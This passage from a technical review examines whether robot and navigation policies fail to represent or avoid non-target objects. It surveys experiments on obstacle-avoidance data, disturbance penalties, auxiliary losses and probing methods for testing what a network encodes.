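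To find out what the policy relied on, the researchers combined the robot's camera image from one run with the ceiling images from another. The predicted route followed the robot's heading, not the forklifts. In the demonstrations, the robot always made the same slight turn before crossing to another aisle, so the policy had learned to treat that turn as the signal to cross.

The researchers then let the policy drive until it strayed, and recorded a planner steering it back. After further training that included just six of these recoveries, the policy succeeded in every run and took the shortest route in 91.7% of them. The same amount of extra training without recoveries left the success rate at 75.0%. The forklifts had been visible in the input throughout, and the training data determined whether the policy responded to them. Each result comes from a single training run, and without a probe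 we can't tell whether the earlier policy had encoded the forklifts.

For robot arms, demonstrations of avoiding obstacles help less reliably. Zou and colleagues used a motion planner to generate paths around obstacles and fine-tuned a separate policy for each setting. They tried several amounts of data, and performance peaked at 1,500 demonstrations. In this table, an episode counts as a success only if there was no collision, and all figures are percentages.

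| Task and obstacle | Collision, π0.5 | Collision after avoidance training | Safe success, π0.5 | Safe success after avoidance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, static | 87.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| Picking up a cube, moving | 93.3 | 51.6 | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| Stowing objects, static | 59.0 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Stowing objects, moving | 61.6 | 23.3 | 2.6 | 47.8 |
| Stacking cubes, static | 73.2 | 74.7 | 17.3 | 0.6 |
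| Stacking cubes, moving | 70.1 | 60.7 | 12.5 | 6.4 |

After fine-tuning, collisions fell by roughly half or more in the first four settings, so the lack of detours in the original data probably caused many of the earlier collisions. That cannot be the only cause, because the stacking policy still hit static obstacles about three-quarters of the time. The fine-tuned policies also became worse at some precise movements that the original could make, such as grasping an irregular object.

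Zou and colleagues did better with a separate controller that received the VLA's intended path and the obstacles' positions. The controller was penalized for collisions during training, and it reduced the collision rate to 8–34% across the six settings. This result does not show how much the penalty contributed, because the controller also gained the obstacles' positions. On a real arm, with 15 trials per setting, the controller reduced the collision rate from 73–100% to 20–40%.

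Rasouli and colleagues also tested demonstrations with clutter on a real robot arm. They first fine-tuned π0 on 42 demonstrations of each skill with only the objects it needed on the table, then added 45 more with other objects present. Collisions fell from 38% to 27%, and safe success rose from 33% to 48%. Some of that gain may have come from having about twice as many demonstrations, since they did not test adding 45 demonstrations without clutter. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a larger simulated benchmark, likewise found that more varied data made policies safer but did not fully solve the problem.

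### When touching a wall costs nothing

Navigation agents that learn from reward can have even less reason to avoid contact. Habitat, a simulator common in navigation research, can let an agent that walks into a wall slide along it. An agent that takes a 25-centimetre step at 30 degrees to the wall still moves about 22 centimetres along it. If the reward depends only on progress and success, bumping along the wall may be efficient. A real robot that tried this might get stuck or damage something. Collisions in such a simulator are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent knows the wall is there.

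A robot can also reach its goal on every run while passing close to other objects. In another of Vierling and colleagues' warehouse tasks, two versions of their policy reached the named object in all 50 runs. On average, one came within 0.71 metres of a shelf and the other within 1.27 metres, compared with 1.47 metres in the demonstrations. When the researchers kept the network's onboard image encoder frozen during fine-tuning, the robot drove into a shelf in five of 50 runs. Adapting the encoder to the new building apparently helped the robot avoid the shelves, although they were never its goal.

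### A memorised movement in a changed scene

Adding an obstacle changes the policy's input image, and some policies perform badly after any change. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the target object in LIBERO scenes away from its usual place. The success of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 tolerated displacements of up to about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to fetch, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped empty air.

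A robot arm that repeats a memorised path will hit any object placed on that path, and it will also miss its target if the target moves. Its movements do not depend on the current scene, so its collisions are not evidence that training on a goal weakens the representation of non-target objects in particular.

This probably explains only part of π0.5's results on SafeLIBERO. The filter repeatedly pushed the arm off its intended path, yet π0.5 still completed the task in up to 87.5% of episodes. A policy that replayed a fixed sequence of movements would have struggled to do that. But the targets stayed fairly close to their usual places, so π0.5 may still have memorized roughly where to go.

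### Two demonstrations around an obstacle

A robot can also fail even when all its demonstrations avoid the obstacle. In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two demonstrations that began with the same image and instruction but detoured in opposite directions. They did this in one scene with an obstacle and one without.

Suppose the two demonstrations call for a sideways movement $a$ of 10 centimetres to the left ($-10$) and to the right ($+10$). A policy trained to minimise squared error has to choose one value of $a$ that minimises

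$$(a+10)^2+(a-10)^2$$

The answer is zero, which sends the arm straight ahead. With absolute error, $\lvert a+10\rvert+\lvert a-10\rvert$ is the same for every value between −10 and 10, so training does not favor a demonstrated detour over a path through the middle. Better knowledge of the obstacle does not change this, because both demonstrations started from the same scene.

The results fit this account. Policies trained with squared or absolute error succeeded in 100% of trials without an obstacle and 0% with one. A policy that predicted a range of possible movements and executed the median had the same success rates. When Wang and colleagues sampled from that range instead, success with the obstacle rose only to 6% or 13%, depending on the sampling method, compared with 92% and 95% without it.

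Averaging does not fully explain the failures, because a flow-matching policy, which can in principle learn two separate routes, also scored 0% with the obstacle. The figures measure task success and do not show how many failures were collisions. Two demonstrations are also very little training data. Still, people will reach around a vase on different sides, and a policy that blends their movements may head for the vase even if it represents the vase accurately.

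### Training the network to find obstacles

If missing representations caused most collisions, teaching a network about obstacles should reduce them. In *MOSAIC*, Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026) started with a version of π0.5 trained on both clean and cluttered scenes. They trained it further to outline the target, the destination and the obstacles in its camera image, and to direct attention to obstacles near the arm. They also added depth measurements for the target and destination.

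In cluttered scenes, success rose from 52.7% to 57.8%, but so did collisions, from 39.7% to 44.8%. Safe success improved only slightly, from 39.7% to 41.3%. In example attention maps, the new policy concentrated on places where the arm might hit something, which the original often did not. Shi and colleagues suggest that the new policy has more opportunities to collide because it attempts and completes more movements in clutter.

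The result makes it less likely that this policy collided with obstacles mainly because it failed to represent them. It does not rule this out, because the researchers did not probe the original network, which may already have encoded the obstacles. The new training also did not directly penalize collisions, so the policy had little reason to use whatever it learned about obstacles to avoid them.

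### Avoidance that may have survived fine-tuning

A robot that reliably walks around objects must be using information about where they are, so avoiding objects is better evidence about what it represents than colliding with them.

Vierling and colleagues observed something like this on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. They started with OmniVLA, a policy already trained on a large amount of navigation data, and fine-tuned it on less than ten minutes of laboratory demonstrations that contained no obstacle avoidance. They then placed a bin between the robot and the traffic cone it had to reach. In a second run, they put two warning signs in front of its target, a plant. The robot walked around the bin and between the signs, and reached its target both times.

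Neither obstacle had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so a robot whose latest demonstrations lack detours will not necessarily collide with things. The most likely explanation is that the policy kept some ability to avoid obstacles from its earlier navigation training. π0.5 also had extensive earlier training, but training for arm movements may have included far fewer detours.

Two runs are very weak evidence, and Vierling and colleagues present them only as qualitative. A robot that hit half of all obstacles would still get through two runs cleanly a quarter of the time, and one that hit 78% would do so about one time in twenty. Both runs were on the same side of one room, and the researchers did not repeat them with a policy that lacked the earlier navigation training. Spot also has built-in obstacle avoidance, so we can credit the policy with the detours only if that was switched off.

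## Experiments that add an auxiliary objective or a cost

If training on reward alone does little to make a network represent the vase, engineers can add an auxiliary objective, a second training loss that makes the network represent its surroundings, or they can deduct reward when the robot disturbs something. Training the same agent with and without the addition also tests what it learns from the original training. An auxiliary objective should help little if the agent already represented everything, and a penalty should change its behavior substantially if that was all it lacked.

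### Matching the agent's memory to a scene graph

Singh, Salvador and colleagues trained agents to find objects in simulated houses (*A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents*, 2022; published in 2023 as *Scene Graph Contrastive Learning for Embodied Navigation*). A frozen, pretrained image network turned each camera view into features, a memory combined those features over time, and the actor and critic both took the memory as input. The agents trained in 10,000 houses for 350 million steps. Their goals were 16 kinds of object, including vases. The houses also contained more than 80 other kinds that were never goals.

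The auxiliary objective uses information the simulator already has. As the agent moves, the simulator builds a graph of what the agent has seen. The nodes are the agent, the room and each nearby object that has come into view. Each object's node stores its type and its position relative to the agent. Links record relations, such as a mug being on a table. An object stays in the graph after the agent turns away from it, and the simulator keeps updating its relative position.

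One network then encodes the graph at step $t$ as a vector $w_t$, and another converts the agent's memory at that step into a vector $u_t$. Over $H$ steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\exp(u_t\cdot w_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{H}\exp(u_t\cdot w_s)}$$

The fraction is the probability of matching the memory to the right graph. With 36 graphs, guessing gives a loss of about 3.6, and a confident correct match gives a loss near zero. The wrong graphs come from other episodes and from other moments in the same episode. Graphs from neighbouring steps are the hardest to tell apart, because the only difference may be a vase that has just come into view.

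The loss covers every object the agent has seen, whatever its goal, so it treats the vase and the cup alike. This encourages the memory to encode the vase but does not guarantee that it will. When the agent moves, its position relative to every object changes, so a memory that tracked only the sink could often pick the right graph.

### Success with four training objectives

Singh and colleagues compared this loss with two others in houses the agents had not seen. One, called CPC|A, trains the memory to identify what the agent will observe next, given its actions. The other trains the agent to report which objects are visible at each step.

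| Training | Success (%) | Path efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| Reward and scene graphs | 70.8 | 48.6 |
| Reward and predictive loss | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| Reward and visibility loss | 54.8 | 40.3 |

In RoboTHOR, a set of apartments unlike the training houses, training with scene graphs raised success from 41.0% to 53.2%. Much of the gain seems to come from better recognition. The agent trained on reward alone stopped at the wrong place in 45% of episodes, compared with 14.9% for the agent trained with scene graphs.

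The visibility loss's poor result is surprising, since knowing whether an object is in view should help an agent find it. Singh and colleagues suspect that negative examples dominated the loss. Most kinds of object are out of view at any moment, so a network can score well by always answering "not visible". That explains why the loss might teach little, but not why the agent did worse than one trained with no extra loss.

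Another experiment suggests a further reason. When the researchers removed objects from the graph as soon as they left the agent's view, success in RoboTHOR fell to 34.8%, below the 41.0% for reward alone, and the agent stopped wrongly in 60.6% of episodes. They think this version trained the memory to hold only the current view. The visibility loss also covers only the current view, so it may have displaced information the agent needed to explore. Success fell less, to 48.1%, when the researchers removed the objects' positions from the graph.

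### Objects that were never goals

The first direct test of neglect used linear probes. The researchers moved both agents along the same paths and used the probes to predict from each agent's memory whether each kind of object was in view and whether the agent had seen it earlier in the episode. The probes scored higher on the agent trained with scene graphs for almost every kind of object, and also for free space, especially behind the agent.

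Both agents used the same frozen image network, so the extra loss changed what the later layers and the memory kept, not the image features. Without the extra loss, some information the image network had extracted did not reach the memory in a form a linear probe could read. This fits the explanation that a network encodes information and then loses it. But the researchers did not probe an untrained baseline, so the result does not show whether reward training removed the information or failed to preserve it.

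Comparing goal and non-goal objects would be more informative. If training on goals causes neglect, the agent trained on reward alone should encode its 16 goal categories better than the other 80 or so, after allowing for differences in size and frequency. Neither the paper nor its supplement separates the probe scores this way. The supplement also reports a probe for whether the agent had returned to an earlier position. Scene graphs raised the probe's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so the agent's memory held little readable information about where it had been, with or without scene graphs.

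The second test used objects that had been present in the training houses but had never been goals. Singh and colleagues froze each agent's memory network. They then retrained only the actor, the critic and the part that encodes the goal, for 2 million steps on each of ten random sets of five new goals. Scene graphs improved success on all ten sets, raising the average from 20.3% to 31.6%.

The gain varied widely between sets of objects. Success rose from 5.6% with reward alone to 18.1% for pots, eggs, mobile phones, CDs and toilet paper, and from 31.4% to 62.3% for a set that included microwaves, dining tables and sinks. For drawers, sinks, sink basins, laundry hampers and desk lamps, it rose only from 53.0% to 55.5%. Training on 16 goals with reward alone therefore left enough information in memory to find some other objects about half the time.

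This is good evidence that training on reward alone left the memory less useful for new goals than it could have been. It is weaker evidence about how well the memory represented the objects, because finding an egg also requires searching the house well, and the agents trained with scene graphs generally searched for longer. A third agent trained on the new goals from the start would have shown how much of the remaining failure was due to the frozen memory and how much to the difficulty of finding eggs.

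### Moving one object without disturbing others

Singh and colleagues also trained an agent with an arm to carry an object to a given place. Scene graphs raised its success rate from 47.9% to 51.2%, and its rate of success without disturbing any other object from 22.6% to 25.0%. The second rate rose mainly because the agent completed more tasks overall, since the share of its successes that disturbed nothing else hardly changed, from 47% to 49%. The extra loss also lengthened training from 80 to 100 hours, even though the researchers computed it at only a fifth of the steps.

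Better knowledge of surrounding objects did little to make this agent avoid them, as we would expect if it also lacked a reason to avoid them. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of task to test two remedies separately: improving an agent's knowledge of objects and giving it a reason to avoid them.

Their first remedy was to train the network to estimate, from the memory and the chosen action, the probability that the action would move some other object by more than about a millimetre. Earlier probes often failed to find combined features of this kind. About 90% of actions disturbed nothing, so the researchers used a loss designed for rare events, which guards against the kind of imbalance that may have weakened the visibility loss.

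The second remedy was a penalty. If $d_t$ is the total distance of all non-target objects from their starting positions, the new reward is

$$r'_t=r_t+\lambda(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

With $\lambda=15$, the value used in the experiments, pushing a vase 10 centimetres incurs a penalty of 1.5, and putting it back cancels the penalty. Trained agents moved objects and then put them back in about 5% of episodes. The penalty depends on how far an object moves, not on whether it breaks, so it is no larger for a vase that topples and shatters within 10 centimetres than for a book that slides just as far.

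The table gives averages over five training runs of 45 million steps each. The agents were tested in new rooms with new objects. In the "added later" rows, the penalty began after 20 million steps.

| Training | Success (%) | Success without disturbance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 82.7 | 35.5 |
| Disturbance prediction | 83.5 | 37.2 |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0 | 10.5 |
| Penalty from the start and prediction | 1.4 | 0.9 |
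| Penalty added later | 80.1 | 46.5 |
| Penalty added later and prediction | 81.3 | 47.1 |

Prediction alone raised the rate of success without disturbance by 1.7 points, while the later penalty raised it by 11. The penalty also raised the share of successes that involved no disturbance from about 43% to 58%, so many of the original disturbances seem to have happened because nothing discouraged them. But training with a penalty may also have taught the network more about the objects, and Ni and colleagues did not probe the network, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of incentive from that of knowledge.

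Disturbance prediction sped up learning, raising ordinary success from 73.3% to 78.3% after 20 million steps without a penalty. By the end of training, though, two general-purpose auxiliary objectives combined with the later penalty gave 46.7% and 46.9% success without disturbance, almost the same as disturbance prediction. Learning specifically which actions move things therefore helped little more than improving the representation in other ways.

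Penalizing disturbance from the start failed because it discouraged the agent from learning the task. In the failed runs, the agent usually picked up the target, collected the reward for doing so, and ended the episode within about seven steps, before it could knock anything over. A standard method for learning under safety constraints did little better, succeeding without disturbance 15.2% of the time at one setting and never at another.

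Even the best agent disturbed something in about four of every ten successes. Some of this could be due to its limited view, since neither a loss nor a penalty can teach an agent to encode the position of an object it never sees. Before these experiments, the researchers had noticed that the agent often disturbed objects it could not turn to look at, so they gave it extra camera and arm movements.

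### Costs for imitation-trained robots

An imitation-trained robot has no reward from which to subtract a penalty, but engineers can add a cost to its imitation loss. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, did so for a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle. During training, they calculated where each predicted movement would put the parts of the arm, and how far each part would be from the obstacle. The loss is

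$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{avg}\big[\max(0,\delta-d)^2\big]$$

where $d$ is the clearance and $\delta$ the safety margin. The average covers only the points inside the margin. If the margin is 5 centimetres, an elbow that would pass 2 centimetres from the vase adds 9 to the average and an elbow 6 centimetres away is left out.

Imitation alone penalises every departure from the demonstrated movement in the same way. A prediction 3 centimetres too far left receives the same penalty as one 3 centimetres too far right, even if only the left one hits the vase. The added term increases the penalty for the dangerous error. The robot receives only camera images and an instruction, so it can reduce this term reliably only if it encodes the obstacle's position from the images and uses it to move the arm.

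Wei and colleagues found that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the added loss improved both clearance and reaching accuracy and helped the policy learn from fewer demonstrations. However, the task favoured the method. Each scene had one target cube and one obstacle cube, and the researchers always placed the obstacle close to the arm's natural path. Success required clearance, so the obstacle was part of the task, unlike a vase off to the side.

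The method needs the obstacle's shape and position only during training. Zou and colleagues' separate safety controller needs this information while the robot is working, and on the real arm the researchers used printed markers and an extra camera to provide it.

When Shi and colleagues trained a network to find obstacles without adding a cost, both success and collisions rose in cluttered scenes. The extra training also raised success by 9.7 points in scenes with an altered appearance. They had considered giving the movement layers depth measurements for obstacles, as they did for the target and destination, but found this unsuitable.

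In *SafeDojo* (2026), a learned model generates video of what would follow from a VLA's candidate movements, and separate branches of an evaluator estimate task progress and danger. The paper treats making progress and avoiding danger as inherently conflicting, which fits Ni and colleagues' finding that agents gave up when the penalty came too early. The drawback is that the robot has to learn from images what counts as danger, so its estimate of danger can fail in the same scenes as the policy.

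### Fewer accidents without better anticipation

In driving simulators, an agent usually incurs a cost only when it collides. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added scores from a frozen vision-language model to try to warn the agent earlier. The rate of catastrophes in the hardest traffic setting fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in a separate racing task they found no evidence that the scores anticipated collisions. The lower rate therefore does not prove that the agent learned to foresee accidents, because the scores may have made the driving safer in some other way.

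Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add an external guard that checks its actions, as Park and colleagues do with KNOWS. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, added such a guard to five navigation agents that follow spoken-style directions. In simulations where collisions stopped the agent, the guard cut collision steps by 62–98% and raised the success rate by 6.9–29.3 percentage points. In simulations where the agent could slide along obstacles, the success rate did not change, but the share of collision-free successes rose by 4.1–12.4 percentage points.

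Depth measurements and the agent's recent movements predicted collisions better than signals taken from the policy. The actions ranked just below the policy's top-ranked action were also rarely safe, so substituting one of them would seldom have helped. Both findings suggest that avoiding obstacles had little influence on how these policies ranked actions, though their internal layers might still have encoded the obstacles. A guard has to detect obstacles itself, and adding one does not change what the policy encodes or uses.

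### Reconstructing the image

A more general remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its camera images as well. A perfect reconstruction has to include the vase, even if the reward does not depend on it. Das and colleagues' exploring agent, described earlier, retained far more information about the objects in a room when it also learned to generate images. However, a good reconstruction can still leave out a small object.

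For example, suppose the vase covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. If the vase differs from the table by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, drawing the table in place of the vase adds $16\times0.5^2=4$ to the squared error. An error of about 0.03 in the brightness of every other pixel adds about as much. A network with limited capacity may therefore reduce its error more by slightly improving the wallpaper than by drawing the vase.

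*Dreaming* (2020) modifies Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world by reconstructing images and then trains its policy on futures imagined by that model. Dreamer had trouble in a task with a thin pole and in manipulation tasks with small key objects, but not in manipulation tasks with large ones. The paper calls this problem "object vanishing". The modified agent drops reconstruction and learns by telling matching observations from mismatched ones. It did better on the small objects, but in a running task it failed to capture the checked pattern of the floor, which it needed to judge its speed. *DreamingV2* (2022) adds that reconstruction makes world models sensitive to shadows and unfamiliar objects that are irrelevant to the task.

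Dreamer has more difficulty when the background is busy. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained it to make a simulated cheetah run, using models of three sizes. With a plain background, even the smallest model did nearly as well as the largest. With a video playing behind the cheetah, all three did much worse, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The running task had not changed, so the video must have been taking up capacity. In another task, Dreamer's reconstruction confused a yellow distractor block with the blue block it had to move.

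*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) reports that reconstruction is essential to DreamerV3's performance but can make it miss crucial objects when there are visual distractions. The MuDreamer agent instead learns to predict future value and its own past actions. This made it more robust to distractions, but neither prediction requires information about an object, such as a vase, that affects neither reward nor the agent's movement.

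In an example from *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), an object disappeared from a model's predicted video of a LIBERO task even while the robot arm was carrying it, between steps 28 and 40, and reappeared only in the basket. The paper also cites evidence that a model's pixel accuracy is a poor indicator of how useful its predictions are for choosing actions.

Reconstruction therefore changes what a network encodes, but it favours things that are large or high in contrast, whether or not they matter, and it does not train the policy to use them. The alignment loss that Kachaev and colleagues applied to VLAs avoids part of this problem by training the model to match the features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels, so a small object has more influence on the loss if that network represents it strongly.

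### Methods that remove distractors

A separate group of methods tries to make agents ignore more of what they see. Fu and colleagues trained two models side by side. The task model learns to predict the reward. The distractor model is trained so that nobody could predict the reward from its features. Together they redraw the camera image $o$ as

$$\hat o=M\odot\hat o^{+}+(1-M)\odot\hat o^{-}$$

where $\hat o^{+}$ is the task model's picture, $\hat o^{-}$ is the distractor model's, and the mask $M$ decides how much each contributes to every pixel. Only the task model feeds the policy. The method clearly outperformed Dreamer on many tasks with distracting backgrounds.

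A light vase with no penalty belongs in the distractor model because it does not help predict the reward. The network as a whole may still encode the vase, since the distractor model also has to redraw the full image by itself. But the design gives the policy no access to the distractor model, so the policy cannot use what that model encodes about the vase.

The method also assumes that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the world change independently. That is reasonable for wallpaper but false for a vase within reach of the arm. In the block-moving task, the researchers had switched off collisions between objects, so the moving block passed through the distractors and ignoring them was harmless. The same policy could do damage on a real table.

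*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) relies on reward even more directly. It trains a network to predict the sequence of rewards that would follow from a fixed sequence of actions. Changing the background of an image doesn't change these rewards, so the network can ignore the background. It can also ignore whether a vase on a table is intact or broken, if nobody penalises the damage. If the damage were penalised at an evening inspection, the reward sequences for the two vases would differ only if they extended to the evening.

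*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) uses an object detector instead of the reward to decide which parts of the image the agent sees. In Atari games, the method blacks out everything except the detected objects. This prevented a well-known shortcut in Pong, where agents watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Every agent scored a perfect 21 in the normal game. When the opponent stopped moving at certain times, the agent with the ordinary image scored about −4, while an agent that saw only the detected objects, in their original form, scored 20.

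This approach would keep the vase, provided the detector recognises vases, but it can discard things that matter later. In Riverraid, a game about flying along a river, masking removed the river. Agents could play the training game without seeing it, and the masked agents scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly above the 7,849 of the agent with the full image. In a version with a differently shaped river, the masked agents scored only 2,705–2,932, against 6,689 with the full image.

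Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define relevance in a third way. They alter the colours and textures of each image and train one part of the representation, called the content, to stay the same. A second part, called the style, holds whatever else is needed to recover the original features. They also train the content to predict its own next state from the robot's action, and they pass only the content to the policy.

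The definition allows a vase's position to count as either content or style. The position could be content because it stays the same when the vase's colour changes. But content that left out the vase would be just as stable under a change of colour and would have less to predict, and the position could then be part of the style. Whether the policy learns about the vase therefore depends on details of training that the definition does not specify.

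### Telling the vase from the wallpaper

We want a robot that fetches cups to ignore the wallpaper and remember the vase, but neither affects its reward. The more strictly a method removes information the reward does not require, the more reliably it removes information about the vase, and more training does not help.

One way to tell the vase and the wallpaper apart without asking people is to check which of them the robot can move with its arm. However, Fu and colleagues point out that a network easily learns about the arm it controls directly but not about an object that the arm pushes. The falling fruit in Rakelly and colleagues' catching game was a similar case. A robot that never touched a vase in training would also have no evidence that it could move one.

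Labels from people can help if they cover what the model needs to represent. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) trained models to infer an agent's actions from unlabelled video. The models had to predict the next image, so they encoded every change on the screen, including movement in the background. Supplying the true actions for 2.5% of the data raised later performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. Because those labels show which changes the agent's own movements caused, they would help the model separate the arm from a television in the background, but they would not train it to attend to a vase at rest.

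However, a large network may not need to forget the vase to keep it from interfering with fetching the cup. In the networks that Jaffe and colleagues trained only on correct answers, the distracting birds remained easy to decode but did little harm. Nikulin and colleagues found that giving their model a much larger code, with 8,192 values instead of 128, improved its record of the true actions even though the code also had room for more background.

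### Training on more varied goals

Engineers could sometimes give the agent a goal that involves vases instead of adding a loss about them. The theorems on general agents suggest this remedy. It also trains the agent to use what it knows about vases, at least when its goal concerns them.

The experiments give only indirect evidence that training on a wider set of goals improves an agent's memory for new ones. Singh and colleagues varied the auxiliary loss but kept the number of goal categories at 16. Their frozen-memory test therefore shows how badly a memory can serve new goals, but it doesn't measure how much a wider set of original goals would improve that memory. A direct test would train identical agents on, say, 10, 40 and 80 categories and compare how well each represents the same few objects that none of them had to find.

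Their multi-object task is a little more relevant to the question. The agent had to find two or three objects in order, and learned what the next one was only after finding the previous one, so it could benefit from remembering things it had passed. Scene graphs raised success from 34.4% to 36.7% with two objects and from 13.3% to 21.4% with three. A sequence of goals evidently did not, on its own, make the agent trained on reward remember everything useful, or the extra loss would have added less.

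Goals also have to vary within the same scene. The vision-language-action models that Jiang and colleagues tested had trained on many goals but only one per scene, and their behavior mostly stayed the same when the instruction changed. To learn that the vase on a table might matter, a robot needs training in which the goal sometimes involves the cup on that table and sometimes the vase.

Singh and colleagues retrained only part of their agent because repeating the full training for every new set of goals would take too much computing, and a robot arm would also need new demonstrations. Training a robot to fetch vases as well as cups would still not teach it to leave the vases alone while it fetches a cup. For that, the goals or the reward must also cover the state of the table when the robot finishes.

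## How to test whether an agent neglects its surroundings

Most experiments so far can rule out only one or two of the four explanations for a broken vase. To separate all four, researchers would need several measurements on the same robot and vase. The test below assumes a robot that can fetch either a cup or a vase when told to, and a simulator that records the position of every object.

### Giving the vase both roles

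If a probe locates a cup that the robot fetches better than a vase that it ignores, the vase may simply be harder to see. Swapping the objects' roles separates the effect of role from that of appearance. The tester records the network's activity on a camera image with the instruction "fetch the cup", then on the identical image with "fetch the vase". Each object covers the same pixels both times, so only the instruction can change how well a probe locates it. If probes find the cup in both roles and the vase in neither, the vase's role does not explain why they miss it.

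The probe should read the network before the arm moves, because movement toward the vase reveals its location and would inflate the score when the vase is the target. Layers that process the image before the instruction arrives will give the same score whether the vase is the target or a bystander, so only later layers can show an effect. In the last layers, the target should score higher even in a well-designed robot, because the network has to encode which way to reach. A gap between the target's and bystander's scores is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and the bystander's score needs to be compared with other baselines.

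The objects' positions must also vary independently of each other, and each object must have stood in every position equally often during training. Otherwise the robot may rely on where an object usually stood. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of visual robustness, distractors with the target's colour or shape had a limited effect, but success collapsed when a distractor stood in the target's usual place.

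Swapping instructions shows how the current goal affects a trained network. To measure the effect of training, researchers need two copies of the network, one sometimes trained to fetch vases and one never trained to do so. They can then probe both for a vase that is present but irrelevant to the current task.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026; not the Jiang whose team changed robots' instructions) made this kind of comparison with strings of brackets. One group of small transformers learned to report the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to report how many brackets were open. In the second-to-last layer, a linear probe for bracket type scored 96% on the first group and 54% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The training target alone caused this difference. However, the difference did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters, so a result from a small network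 may not hold for a large robot policy.

### What to compare the probe with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis of a trained network on a randomised copy, which for the robot is the untrained baseline. The paper reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

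The pretrained encoder is a separate baseline, because most of what a probe finds may come from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* measured the effect of pretraining by training language models with either pretrained or random word vectors. In one model, a probe for the tense of the main verb scored 84% with pretrained vectors and 60% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers can also train a probe on shuffled labels, so that each scene is labeled with the vase position from another scene. The probe should then do no better than guessing on new scenes. A higher score would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as near-identical scenes in the training and test sets.

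Passing this check proves little about a quantity that varies smoothly, such as position. *PhysSAE* (2026) probed networks trained to solve physics equations and found that every smooth quantity passed easily. The paper instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and counted a score only if it was above the 95th percentile of the scores from those networks.

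### Selectivity and the choice of probe

A probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

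A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra power barely improved accuracy on the real task and mostly helped it memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

For the vase, we could train the probe to predict which quarter of the table the vase is in. For the control, we would divide the table into 16 cells, give each cell one of four labels at random, and keep those labels fixed across scenes. The probe would then have to predict the label of the vase's cell. Renaming the quarters would not be enough, because a probe learns "quarter three" as easily as "front left".

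Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may already contain what the probe needs. If a robot's network recorded the vase's exact cell, a probe could easily learn random labels for the cells, so low selectivity could mean that the representation is detailed.

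A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the units' activity, so it finds information that the next layer could read directly. A nonlinear probe can also find information held in combinations of units. Running both is useful because if only the nonlinear probe finds the vase, and does so selectively, the network has the information but later layers would need further computation to use it. In Jiang's bracket experiment, a nonlinear probe recovered no more than the linear one from the models trained to count, so the failure was not due to the linear probe's simplicity.

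A probe trained on the raw input shows how much a probe can compute without the agent's representations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes with only 160 parameters, each reading the agent's memory for one square of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved these probes very little, but it improved probes of the raw board a lot. The agent's memory for one square already combined information that a probe of the raw board had to get from the neighbouring squares.

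### Moving the vase inside the network

To test whether the robot uses the vase's position, we need a scene where the position should matter, such as a heavy vase just left of the direct route to the cup. The simplest check is to move the real vase to the right of the route. If the arm's path stays the same, the robot is not using the vase's position in that scene, whatever a probe finds.

If the path does change, researchers can identify which activity is responsible by copying activity from the second scene into a run on the first (activation patching). Copying activity from another scene with the vase in its original place should not change the path, and neither should a random change to the activity of the same size.

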